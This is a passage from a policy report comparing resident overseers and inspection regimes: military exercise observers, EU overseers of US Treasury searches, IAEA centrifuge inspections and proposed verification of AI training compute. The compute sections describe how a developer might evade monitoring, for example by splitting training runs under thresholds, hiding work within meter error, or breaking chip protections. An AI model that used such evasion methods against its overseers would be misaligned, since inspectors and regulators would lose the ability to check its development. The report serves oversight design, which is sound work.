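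Belarus first announced more than 13,000 troops for Zapad-2025. It warned that it would not invite states that had failed to host Belarusian observers, naming Poland, Latvia and Estonia, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In May 2025 it said it would cut the number of troops by almost half. BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025) quotes a defence official who said observation was now voluntary but still promised invitations. Belarus then notified the OSCE of about 6,850 participants, according to the Russian state agency TASS.

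Belarus eventually invited every OSCE state, and 23 countries sent observers, including the United States, Hungary and Türkiye. These figures come from *Russia’s military transparency and NATO countries’ provocative military activities*, in which the Russian diplomat Bushuev (2025) complained that most NATO and EU members had ignored the invitation. Those members gave up a chance to observe the exercise, though only the Belarusian part of it. On the last day of the exercise, President Putin said that 100,000 troops had taken part at 41 training grounds.

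The figures of 6,850 and 100,000 need not contradict each other. The Vienna Document counts troops in one activity under a single operational command, so a government can report one part of a large exercise and treat the rest as separate. Pozirk's *Belarus' defense minister* reports that Lithuania's foreign minister said Zapad exercises were always far larger than declared. But the Polish research institute OSW (2025) expected the 2025 exercise to be significantly smaller than those of 2017 and 2021, and noted that the only public data on the forces sent to Belarus were Lithuanian. Outsiders therefore had little evidence to confirm or dispel suspicions about the exercise.

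Russia makes the same accusation against NATO. Bushuev said that Poland had declared about 8,000 troops for its Iron Defender exercise, while a Polish deputy minister spoke of 30,000. He also said that several NATO exercises involved some 60,000 troops in total, almost ten times as many as the Russian–Belarusian manoeuvres. That is roughly right if one counts only the 6,850 troops in Belarus, but by Putin's count Zapad was larger than those NATO exercises combined.

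A threshold therefore works only with a rule about which activities count as one. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) proposes similar transparency measures for military AI. Any measure based on the size of a training run would also need such a rule, since a developer could otherwise divide the work among several data centres and report each part separately.

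The Vienna Document is still in force, but Russia and the West have largely stopped using it with each other. Germany blames Russia for blocking the regular update since 2016. Russia had let some inspectors in, including a Swiss team that visited the Voronezh and Belgorod regions near Ukraine. In early 2022, before the full invasion, it announced that it would host no more inspections, citing the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association. It stopped taking part in the yearly information exchange in 2023. On the Western side, Graef (2025) describes a "no business as usual" policy among EU and NATO members that rules out military inspections in Russia and Belarus. Bushuev calls Russia's steps "countermeasures" and says that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly refuse to invite Russians.

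### Neutral officers in Korea

Swiss and Swedish officers have watched a coalition, the American-led UN Command, since the Korean armistice of 1953. The armistice created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in the war.

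The commission's main task was to check that neither side brought in additional troops or new types of weapons. Its teams were to inspect five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. Each side accused the other of cheating. In 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South, and the teams in the North then withdrew too. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993, after Czechoslovakia had split, and the Polish one in 1995.

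Switzerland and Sweden each still keep about five officers on the southern side of the border at Panmunjom. Among other things, they observe large American and South Korean exercises and assess whether these appear defensive. Their governments appoint them, but the UN Command gives them access, transport and much of their support. In principle they can report what they see to both sides of the armistice, but for years the North Korean army has not collected the reports they leave in its mailbox.

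The officers may still be useful to the UN Command, which can point to their presence when North Korea calls an exercise a rehearsal for invasion. They may also be useful to South Korea and other governments that read their findings. But they cannot reassure North Korea, which refuses to read them. North Korea can also easily dismiss the findings, even if they are all correct, because the officers observe only one side and rely on that side's help to live there.

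### Europeans inside the US Treasury

The EU's overseers at the US Treasury have much stronger rights. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury began tracing terrorist funding with records it demanded from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks. American newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing its European messages in the United States, so the Treasury needed the EU's consent to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but approved a revised one that July.

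Under this agreement Europe supplies data, the Treasury searches it, and both sides use the results. One check covers the data that leaves Europe, and another covers each search.

1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request for certain categories of data and gives Europol, the EU's police agency, a copy with supporting documents.
2. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, explains why the Treasury needs it for counter-terrorism and is as narrow as possible. The request may not cover payments within the Single Euro Payments Area.
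3. If Europol approves, the request becomes legally binding and SWIFT sends the data in bulk.
4. A Treasury analyst who wants to search the data must record evidence of a link between the subject and terrorism or its financing.
5. Independent overseers can review the search as it happens or afterwards, ask for more justification, and block it if it appears to break the rules.

The European Commission appoints one of the overseers, who now has a deputy. The United States must agree to the choice and grant a security clearance. SWIFT has its own overseers. If an analyst searches for a common surname without a date or country, the overseer can ask what connects the name to the evidence and, if the answer is weak, stop the search before anyone reads hundreds of strangers' payments.

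Joint reviews by the EU and the United States report that the overseers have questioned many searches and blocked a small number, often because the terms were too broad. So few blocked searches could mean that analysts are careful because they know they are being checked, or that the overseers are lenient. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the searches.

Europol's part drew the sharpest criticism. Its Joint Supervisory Body, made up of national data protection authorities, inspected the arrangement in November 2010 and reported in March 2011. The first four requests were almost identical and too abstract to judge against the agreement's conditions, but Europol had approved them all. American officials had given some Europol staff further information orally, on condition that they took no notes, so the supervisors could not verify the reasons for approval. After a later inspection,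 the supervisors reported better paperwork but still described a massive and regular transfer of data. Europol also receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to keep the transfers going.

A member of the European Parliament asked for one of the supervisors' reports, and Europol refused. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, then asked to inspect the report herself, and Europol refused again because the United States did not consent.

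The overseers also see only the Treasury's system. In 2013 the press reported, citing documents from Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had gained access to SWIFT's network by other means. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission consulted Washington, found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement. An overseer who read every Treasury search still could not have determined whether the report was true.

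### Whether a power to block is already control

The Treasury's overseers can block a search that appears to breach the agreed safeguards, but not one they simply consider unwise. They cannot choose suspects, order searches, or decide what American agencies do with the results.

A dominant member might still object that a foreign overseer could stop an urgent search during an attack. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting the search proceed and requiring a review within hours, but the overseer would then have less leverage to make analysts explain themselves. If a consortium will not accept any veto, the closest substitute is probably a rule that no search or operation may start without a recorded justification that the overseer can read the same day.

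### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest resident overseers work at AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are companies, not consortia of states, and no treaty obliges them to admit overseers, but their arrangements deal with the same problem of letting an outsider examine valuable secrets.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

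OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI has admitted more organisations, so one may notice what another misses. Anthropic's terms for METR seem better suited to finding something nobody expected, because an evaluator with an agreed scope may have no right to follow a lead beyond it. The value of outside access also depends heavily on who decides what is confidential. When KBR marked the information it considered confidential in the Iraq audits, it also removed criticism it disputed. Delay can be similarly damaging if a report on a model appears after millions of people have started using it.

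The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner can legally require the bank to hand over documents, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. The AI companies admitted their evaluators voluntarily, so they could presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it.

### Capture and dependence on the host

Overseers who share an office with the people they oversee may adopt their hosts' views. This is called capture, and it can happen without bribery. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one interviewee said that capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

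Depending on the host can weaken even an overseer who thinks independently. The host may control the overseer's building pass, visa and computer account, as well as the explanation of what a file means. Colleagues may be less willing to talk after an overseer publishes a harsh report, and an overseer who expects to be expelled may put off a difficult question and never ask it.

Rotating resident overseers limits their capture by the host. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, normally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. Rotation also loses knowledge, since a newcomer has to learn a complicated system, often from the host's own staff. Staggered terms help because an experienced overseer can train the new one.

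Overseers' pay should come from outside the host. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Goodfire sells its own research tools and has Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, as an investor, which could bias it against OpenAI. The prospect of a future job with the host can also bias an overseer. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined.

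None of this prevents a host from refusing a request, so an overseer also needs the right to report refusals, as the Iraq board did in its published minutes. A resident overseer could publish the date and general subject of each refused request, and the reason given, without revealing what the file contained. Europol's supervisors did something similar in 2011. They told the public that Europol had relied on those unrecorded conversations with the Americans, though they could not disclose what the Americans had said.

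## Inspecting shared technology without learning its secrets

A resident overseer normally gets into a sensitive building by passing a security check and promising confidentiality. That may not satisfy a host whose secret is how a machine works, because an engineer who has seen it cannot unlearn it. Managed access is inspection within limits agreed beforehand. The host and the inspectors decide which rooms, instruments and records will let the inspectors confirm a claim without learning the design.

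The main examples come from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, applies a similar rule under its Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens its inspectors' rights. The preamble to Britain's protocol refers to the agency's need to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" (UK government, 2024).

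*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) explains how a state can restrict inspectors' access at a uranium plant. The state must say in advance where it will restrict access and why, and the restrictions must not prevent the inspectors from reaching a credible conclusion. If the operator hides too much, the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit. The agency then typically announces another visit after the two sides clarify the limits.

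### Urenco's centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2007) puts the boundary between low and high enrichment at 20 per cent and notes that the same equipment can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. A modern plant enriches uranium in thousands of spinning cylinders called centrifuges, which are connected by pipes into groups called cascades.

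Urenco, a company with British, German and Dutch owners, grew out of a treaty the three governments signed in 1970. It guarded its centrifuges from competitors, but the spread of nuclear weapons was a worse danger. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which later enriched uranium for nuclear weapons.

Inspectors could weigh and sample the uranium going in and out of a plant without entering the centrifuge hall, but this would account only for the uranium they were shown. An operator might bring in undeclared uranium and rearrange the pipes, after which a large plant could begin producing highly enriched uranium in less than a day. To rule this out, an outsider had to look inside the hall.

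Arguments about that visit delayed a standard inspection scheme for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a study of government archives. In November 1980, six states with centrifuge technology set up a joint project to settle the matter: Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, also took part.

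The participants considered keeping inspectors out altogether. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a planned plant in Ohio to ten candidate strategies in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, an American contribution to the talks. In one method they examined, the inspector would wait outside while plant staff carried a sealed radiation detector through the hall. The inspector would then need proof that the staff had taken the detector to the right pipe and used it properly. Gordon and colleagues thought this approach was the most technically difficult and possibly unworkable.

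Urenco's three governments also had to agree with one another, and for the first year they often could not. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own inspection deal for the plant at Almelo. Walker accepts that the partnership may have slowed the talks, but argues that shared ownership was a barrier to weapons-making and that, together with the inspection scheme, it was worth the delay. In other consortia, a member willing to admit inspectors may also have to persuade its partners first.

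The project ended in February 1983 with an agreement on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the halls. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* presents this as the best way to protect sensitive information while keeping inspections credible and the burden on operators low. According to the Belfer Center's seminar summary, *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, the participants largely resolved the question of access to the halls through political compromise.

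### Two hours to open the hall

Durst and colleagues set out how the visits worked by 2009. The details for each plant are in a "facility attachment", which the agency negotiates with the state and the operator. A typical visit goes like this:

1. The inspectors notify the national authorities and ask to be in the hall within two hours. They come 4 to 14 times a year, on dates the state cannot predict. Some states do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.
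2. They walk the hall, which should be open to them from end to end, and look for undeclared equipment for feeding in or drawing off uranium.
3. They trace the main pipes and compare them with reference photographs. The photographs stay at the plant in a container that the agency and the national authorities have both sealed.
4. They hold a radiation detector against the pipes to check the enrichment of the gas inside.
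5. They wipe surfaces with cloths, which a laboratory can examine for traces of highly enriched uranium.

The inspectors do not see the centrifuges' rotors, bearings or other internal parts because these stay inside the casings. The operator may also cover instrument displays that would reveal operating conditions. States generally do not permit surveillance cameras in the halls. The agency's rules allow inspectors to take gas samples there, but operators seldom let them.

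The detector also shows how an instrument can protect a secret. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes a "go/no-go" test, which shows the inspector only whether enrichment is below 20 per cent. Britain and Norway later worked on the same idea for nuclear disarmament. In a paper for the 2010 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the UK government described an "information barrier", a device that takes a measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only pass or fail. Both sides have to trust the device, so each will want to examine it before use.

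Visits this rare could easily miss a short violation. The agency wants to detect within a month any diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If visits fall at random, *n* times a year on average, the chance of at least one during a given month is 1 − e^(−n/12), or about 28 per cent for four visits a year and 69 per cent for fourteen. The chance of detection is probably higher, since traces of uranium remain on surfaces after the pipes are back in place, and the agency also inspects the rest of the plant.

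The scheme has lasted and, according to Laughter, became a model for plants in other states, although at first only the project's members committed to all of it. It was less suited to detecting an operator who made extra low-enriched uranium, because that material passes a test set at 20 per cent enrichment. Partly for that reason, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues wanted better instruments in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*.

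North Korea shows how much inspectors lose without any access. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) reports that the IAEA has been unable to carry out safeguards there since April 2009 and relies on satellite images and public information. The IAEA can see signs of activity at a suspected enrichment building but cannot measure the enrichment of the uranium inside.

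### AUKUS and the submarine exemption

Under AUKUS, a partnership announced in September 2021, the United States and the United Kingdom will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will use highly enriched uranium. Australia has promised the IAEA that none of its nuclear material will go into weapons, and the agency would normally verify this by inspection. But it cannot inspect a reactor on a submarine at sea, and the two supplier states keep the reactor's design secret.

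The NPT does not forbid naval reactors, so the agency's standard agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while using it for a permitted military purpose. Under Article 14 of Australia's agreement, which contains this provision, Australia must first arrange with the agency the period and circumstances in which inspections will stop, and must keep it informed of the amount and composition of the material. The agency has no right to classified knowledge of the military activity. No state has yet used the exemption, although Brazil has also opened talks about a submarine.

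The partners offer several assurances instead of letting inspectors see the reactor. Australia will receive the fuel inside sealed, welded power units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. It has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and without reprocessing it could not turn the fuel into a weapon. Inspectors could presumably check a unit's identity and seals before installation and again after removal. They could also use the Additional Protocol, which Australia has accepted, to look for undeclared nuclear work elsewhere in the country.

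China objects that this would be the first transfer of weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-armed states to a state without nuclear weapons. It argues that the transfer violates the purpose of the NPT and that all IAEA members should decide by consensus how to handle it. The agency's Board has discussed AUKUS regularly since November 2021 at China's request. China has a strategic interest in stopping the submarines, but its concern about precedent does not depend on that interest. A government less open than Australia's could claim the same exemption and keep a large quantity of weapons-grade uranium away from inspectors for decades.

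Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported in September 2022 that he was satisfied with the three partners' cooperation so far. China called the report one-sided. Australia then opened formal negotiations with the IAEA on the Article 14 arrangement, and Grossi reported on them in May 2023. The negotiations were still under way at the end of 2025. Grossi has said he will send the finished text to the Board. The partners have undertaken to have the arrangement in place before any reactor fuel reaches Australia, and they plan to deliver the first submarine in the early 2030s, so the text may be years away.

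International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors at Urenco's plants can at least stand beside the casings that hide the centrifuges, but under AUKUS the agency will have to rely for years on what it checked before a submarine sailed.

### What a data centre gives away

A data centre also contains equipment that an outsider can count and secrets that its owner will not show. The most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. If a consortium claimed to have trained no model above an agreed size, an inspector could try several checks before asking to see any weights.

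| Check | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | A meter reading | A rough ceiling on the amount of computing | What the computing was for |
| Chip count | A visit, or a register of serial numbers | The highest speed the site could reach | Whether the chips were busy |
| Network layout | Cabling plans and a walk through the halls | Whether many chips could work closely on one job | Whether they did |
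| Billing and usage records | The operator's files | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Work that nobody recorded |
| Code, data and weights | The software itself | Much of what a job did | Jobs the host did not disclose |

Some of this information is available from a distance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of the engineering behind AI agreements, notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Smaller computing loads are harder to detect this way. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, which would not stand out in a town.

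Usage data can also give clues about the kind of work being done. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and how busy each chip was. But it was tested on cooperative users, and nobody has shown that it would work on an operator trying to disguise training.

Even these lighter checks reveal some sensitive information. A second-by-second power record might show when a training run crashed or how the developers had organised it, and a competitor could infer from a large order for chip time that a new model was coming. An agreement could reduce the risk by giving inspectors weekly totals and letting them see the detailed record only if the totals are inconsistent.

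### A worked example

Suppose a consortium has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses them for 90 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

This is about thirty times the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At this speed, the consortium would pass that threshold in less than three days.

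If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs 140 megawatts, more than 900 times BLOOM's average. Over 90 days it uses about 302 gigawatt-hours.

An inspector who knows only the meter reading and the type of chip can calculate the most computation the consortium could have done. At full speed, the chips could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations with that much electricity. This limit is two and a half times the true figure because the inspector does not know how efficiently the chips worked. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and allowing for that would double the limit.

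The meter doesn't show what the power is used for. The same 140 megawatts could power the training of one very large model, a service answering questions from millions of users, or a climate simulation. It could also power 32 separate training runs, each just under the EU's threshold. Ansari cites a similar calculation in which a developer hides BLOOM's training by splitting it into 58 smaller jobs.

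Small errors matter as well. A 5 per cent meter error would be 7 megawatts, enough to power 5,000 chips. In 90 days those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations and train a model above the EU's level. Uranium inspectors face a similar problem with "material unaccounted for", the gap between the recorded and measured amounts, and may ask for more checks as it approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235. A data-centre agreement would need its own limit on the acceptable gap. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

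Inspectors can cross-check a chip count against metered power, although neither figure can show what the consortium trained. If inspectors find 100,000 chips but the meter shows enough power for 110,000, they have a reason to ask about the difference.

### Checking the work without taking the model

To check some claims, an inspector needs information from inside the software. One proposal, from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, adapts the idea of an information barrier. As Ansari describes it, chips would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and record a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but it changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could then select part of the run and have it repeated on a computer that both sides trust. If the result was close enough to the next saved copy, that part of the record would pass.

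The inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the run's segments. If the consortium had falsified 5 per cent of the segments and the inspectors chose 60 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). This check would catch false records but miss a second training run on chips that made no record, so the inspectors would still need to count chips. Shavit leaves the design of a secure and efficient protocol to future work.

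Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip could certify that it had run a particular safety test and report the result while keeping the model hidden. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, has such an area. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors, sometimes by measuring tiny changes in power or timing. Ansari also reports that the protection did not extend to many chips working together, which training a large model requires.

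### What was ready in 2026

Ansari rated twenty methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Several have versions at different stages.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Usage records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, recognising AI training on cooperative users' machines |
| Near-term | Registers of chips, checks on customers' identity, locating chips by software |
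| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, trusted execution for large AI jobs, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign electronically, limits on networking built into chips |

The location method is relatively simple, but it would show only where a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers might be enough for the whole system and cost less than $1 million over several years.

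On-chip counting would be much more informative. AI chips already contain counters for operations, but their makers designed these to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software might interfere with them. One alternative spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case and passes all the chip's traffic through it. The sealed case is easier to defend but is a single point of failure, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread widely, so a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034.

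Ansari's main conclusion is that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so private laboratories may be further along. But a consortium that wanted to admit inspectors now would mostly have to offer them meters, records and visits.

The review also argues that treaty hardware can be breakable, as long as breaking it leaves evidence. A state with a good laboratory could take apart and alter a few chips, but not thousands. It would do better to plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. This risk is especially awkward if the United States is the dominant member, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. The other members might reasonably want to choose some chips at random and have their own engineers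 examine them.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

Governments first looked to cloud companies for this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that firms renting out computing power keep records for regulators, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The firms already had billing records and basic technical data, which would probably show whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it had used. Checking the training data, or whether the developer had run a safety test, would have required access to the customer's code and data.

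The paper built on an American executive order of October 2023. The order called for reports on large training runs and on clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations a second, which equals the combined speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before rules on identifying foreign cloud customers had taken effect.

Later rules have mostly put the duty on developers. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California passed a law that year for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. Ansari found that the EU, British and American approaches all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

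Heim and colleagues warned that developers might move their work to countries with weaker oversight, and wanted several governments to adopt the scheme together. A consortium avoids part of this problem, since its members could make record-keeping a condition of using the shared machines. But it may have no outside cloud company to keep the records. If the members own the data centre, the people who use the chips and those who log their use could have the same employer.

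### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The two-hour notice works at an enrichment plant because pipes are hard to move in that time. A data centre operator could stop a forbidden job and start a harmless one before inspectors arrived. Enrichment also leaves uranium particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth months later. A finished computation may leave only files, which the host can delete or copy to another site, and inspectors would struggle to tell routine deletion from a cover-up.

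Computing also has no equivalent of the 20 per cent enrichment line. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent is dangerous whoever owns it, and civilian power stations don't need it. A large cluster can train both a medical model and a cyberweapon, using the same chips, power and perhaps much of the same code. An agreement that banned only the cyberweapon would require inspectors to judge the purpose of the work, which the lighter checks cannot show.

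A limit on the number of operations is easier to measure, but it quickly becomes outdated. According to Ansari, the compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, so a limit aimed at the largest projects soon covers many ordinary ones. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally, so a developer could add a dangerous skill without coming near the limit.

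Inspectors of a data centre would therefore need records made while each job was running, since they could not learn enough from surprise visits alone. They could use the visits to check that every chip was connected to the recording system and that nobody had tampered with it.

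## What compute consortia let outsiders see

Meters, chip counts and training records help outsiders only if a compute consortium has to provide them. The founding agreement determines whether it must, and most such agreements are still proposals. But Europe has had a working consortium since 2018, and outsiders can see much of what it does.

### EuroHPC

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers jointly with the countries that host them. More than thirty states take part. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts one of its machines, Jupiter in Germany, at 24,000 AI chips. The paper forecasts five EU "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 such chips each, by 2027.

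The European Commission holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and the participating states share the other half. The Commission can therefore block a decision, but it needs support from the states to pass one. When the board votes on buying a supercomputer, each state's share of the votes depends on what it contributes.

Most of the outside checks on EuroHPC come from general EU law. The European Court of Auditors examines its accounts every year and publishes the findings, and the European Parliament then votes on whether to approve EuroHPC's spending. EU citizens can request documents from EuroHPC and complain to the European Ombudsman if it refuses. EuroHPC also publishes yearly activity reports and lists of projects that have won computing time, so a journalist can often find out, without asking a government, who is training a language model on one of its machines.

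These checks cover EuroHPC's finances more closely than its computing. The Court of Auditors examines whether EuroHPC kept proper accounts and obeyed its rules, and would not normally test what a model can do. EuroHPC allocates only the EU's share of the machine time, generally no more than half, and the host country and its partners allocate the rest under their own rules.

As an EU body, EuroHPC came under an existing auditor and disclosure law, so its founders did not have to create either or persuade a dominant state to accept them. Governments that set up a compute consortium outside the EU would have to negotiate audit rights and disclosure rights separately.

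### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a looser arrangement. Its members want to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chip-making equipment to data centres, and to depend less on China. The first signatories included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

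The founding declaration is a short political statement, not a treaty. It appears to contain no voting rule or review date, no duty to report to anyone outside the group, and no right for outsiders to audit or inspect. Members' parliaments can still question their own ministers, as they can about a military coalition.

This would matter more if the members, who now only coordinate policy, began to share data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the two most competitive places to build them, largely because major projects there move fastest. Both countries belong to Pax Silica, but an outsider's access to a joint site would depend on the contract the partners signed for it.

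Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their sites, power, capital and supply chains, since none can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than 5 per cent of its value. A government that proposed inspections after construction had begun could expect strong resistance if they threatened to delay the opening. Planning for the inspectors' meters and records from the start would be cheaper.

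### What the proposals offer non-members

Several groups have designed closer partnerships in which states would train advanced AI together or jointly police its development. In April 2026, Ansari found that such international proposals were still ideas or in early negotiation.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), one of the earliest proposals, called for a single secure facility to do all the world's advanced AI research and a ban on large training runs elsewhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. Abecassis and colleagues envision a consortium of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could build advanced models together but not alone.

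*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement to stop dangerous AI development, under a council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The newest plan in the table is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

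| Proposal | What non-members may learn | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Nothing guaranteed; research only after vetting | The consortium |
| Belfield | Perhaps redacted risk assessments and test results | Mainly the United States, unless a separate inspectorate has its own rights |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Nothing guaranteed; the members might release models openly | The founding members |
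| Scher and colleagues | Public statements about the use of force and similar measures | The United States and China for most other information |
| Forethought | No reports; non-members in good standing may use some models | The United States, by ordinary vote |

None of the five gives non-members a regular report on the project's work. The designers mostly wanted to prevent theft, a race between rivals or a takeover by one state, and they focused on what members would know.

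Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, even a member state could be kept from seeing the internal research. The facility would have no internet connection, and its scientists could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues thought states would still join for the economic benefits and added safety. They mentioned an auditing body like the IAEA as a possible addition but did not design one.

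The bridge powers would regularly share research findings among themselves, and states could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner. If the founders chose to publish a finished model's weights, outsiders could test the model themselves. Abecassis and colleagues leave that choice to the founders but assume for illustration that the founders would license the models instead. Outsiders would then know that a model existed and could perhaps buy access to it, but they could not check how the partnership had trained it.

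### Belfield's separate inspectorate

Belfield's proposal offers outsiders more. The United States would control the partnership, making the decisions and notifying or consulting its allies, because equal votes might lead to deadlock or let the allies outvote it. The allies could still object, negotiate terms before joining, or leave.

A joint project would find it harder than a national one to hide what it was doing. Its managers would have to tell the partners when a large training run was due, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use. Belfield suggests sharing some of this with adversaries, along with redacted versions of the risk assessments made before training and the tests made before release. A rival government that knew what was coming might be less afraid of a surprise attack, and so less tempted to sabotage the project.

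A separate International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, could also oversee the partnership and the companies licensed to run its models. Outsiders would then have a source of information that did not answer to the project's managers. However, Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies without China, because of American fears of Chinese spying and China's anger at chip export controls. Mostly the same governments would then sit on the boards of both the project and the agency inspecting it. The agency could still catch a careless laboratory, but China would have little reason to believe its reports.

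*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a purely American project with much more specific reporting rules. Technical staff would report at regular intervals (quarterly, for example), whenever the project scaled up its compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. A consortium could use the same triggers for reports to an outside body. Reports triggered by a new ability would be particularly useful, because they could arrive months before the next six-monthly summary.

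### Two states that watch each other

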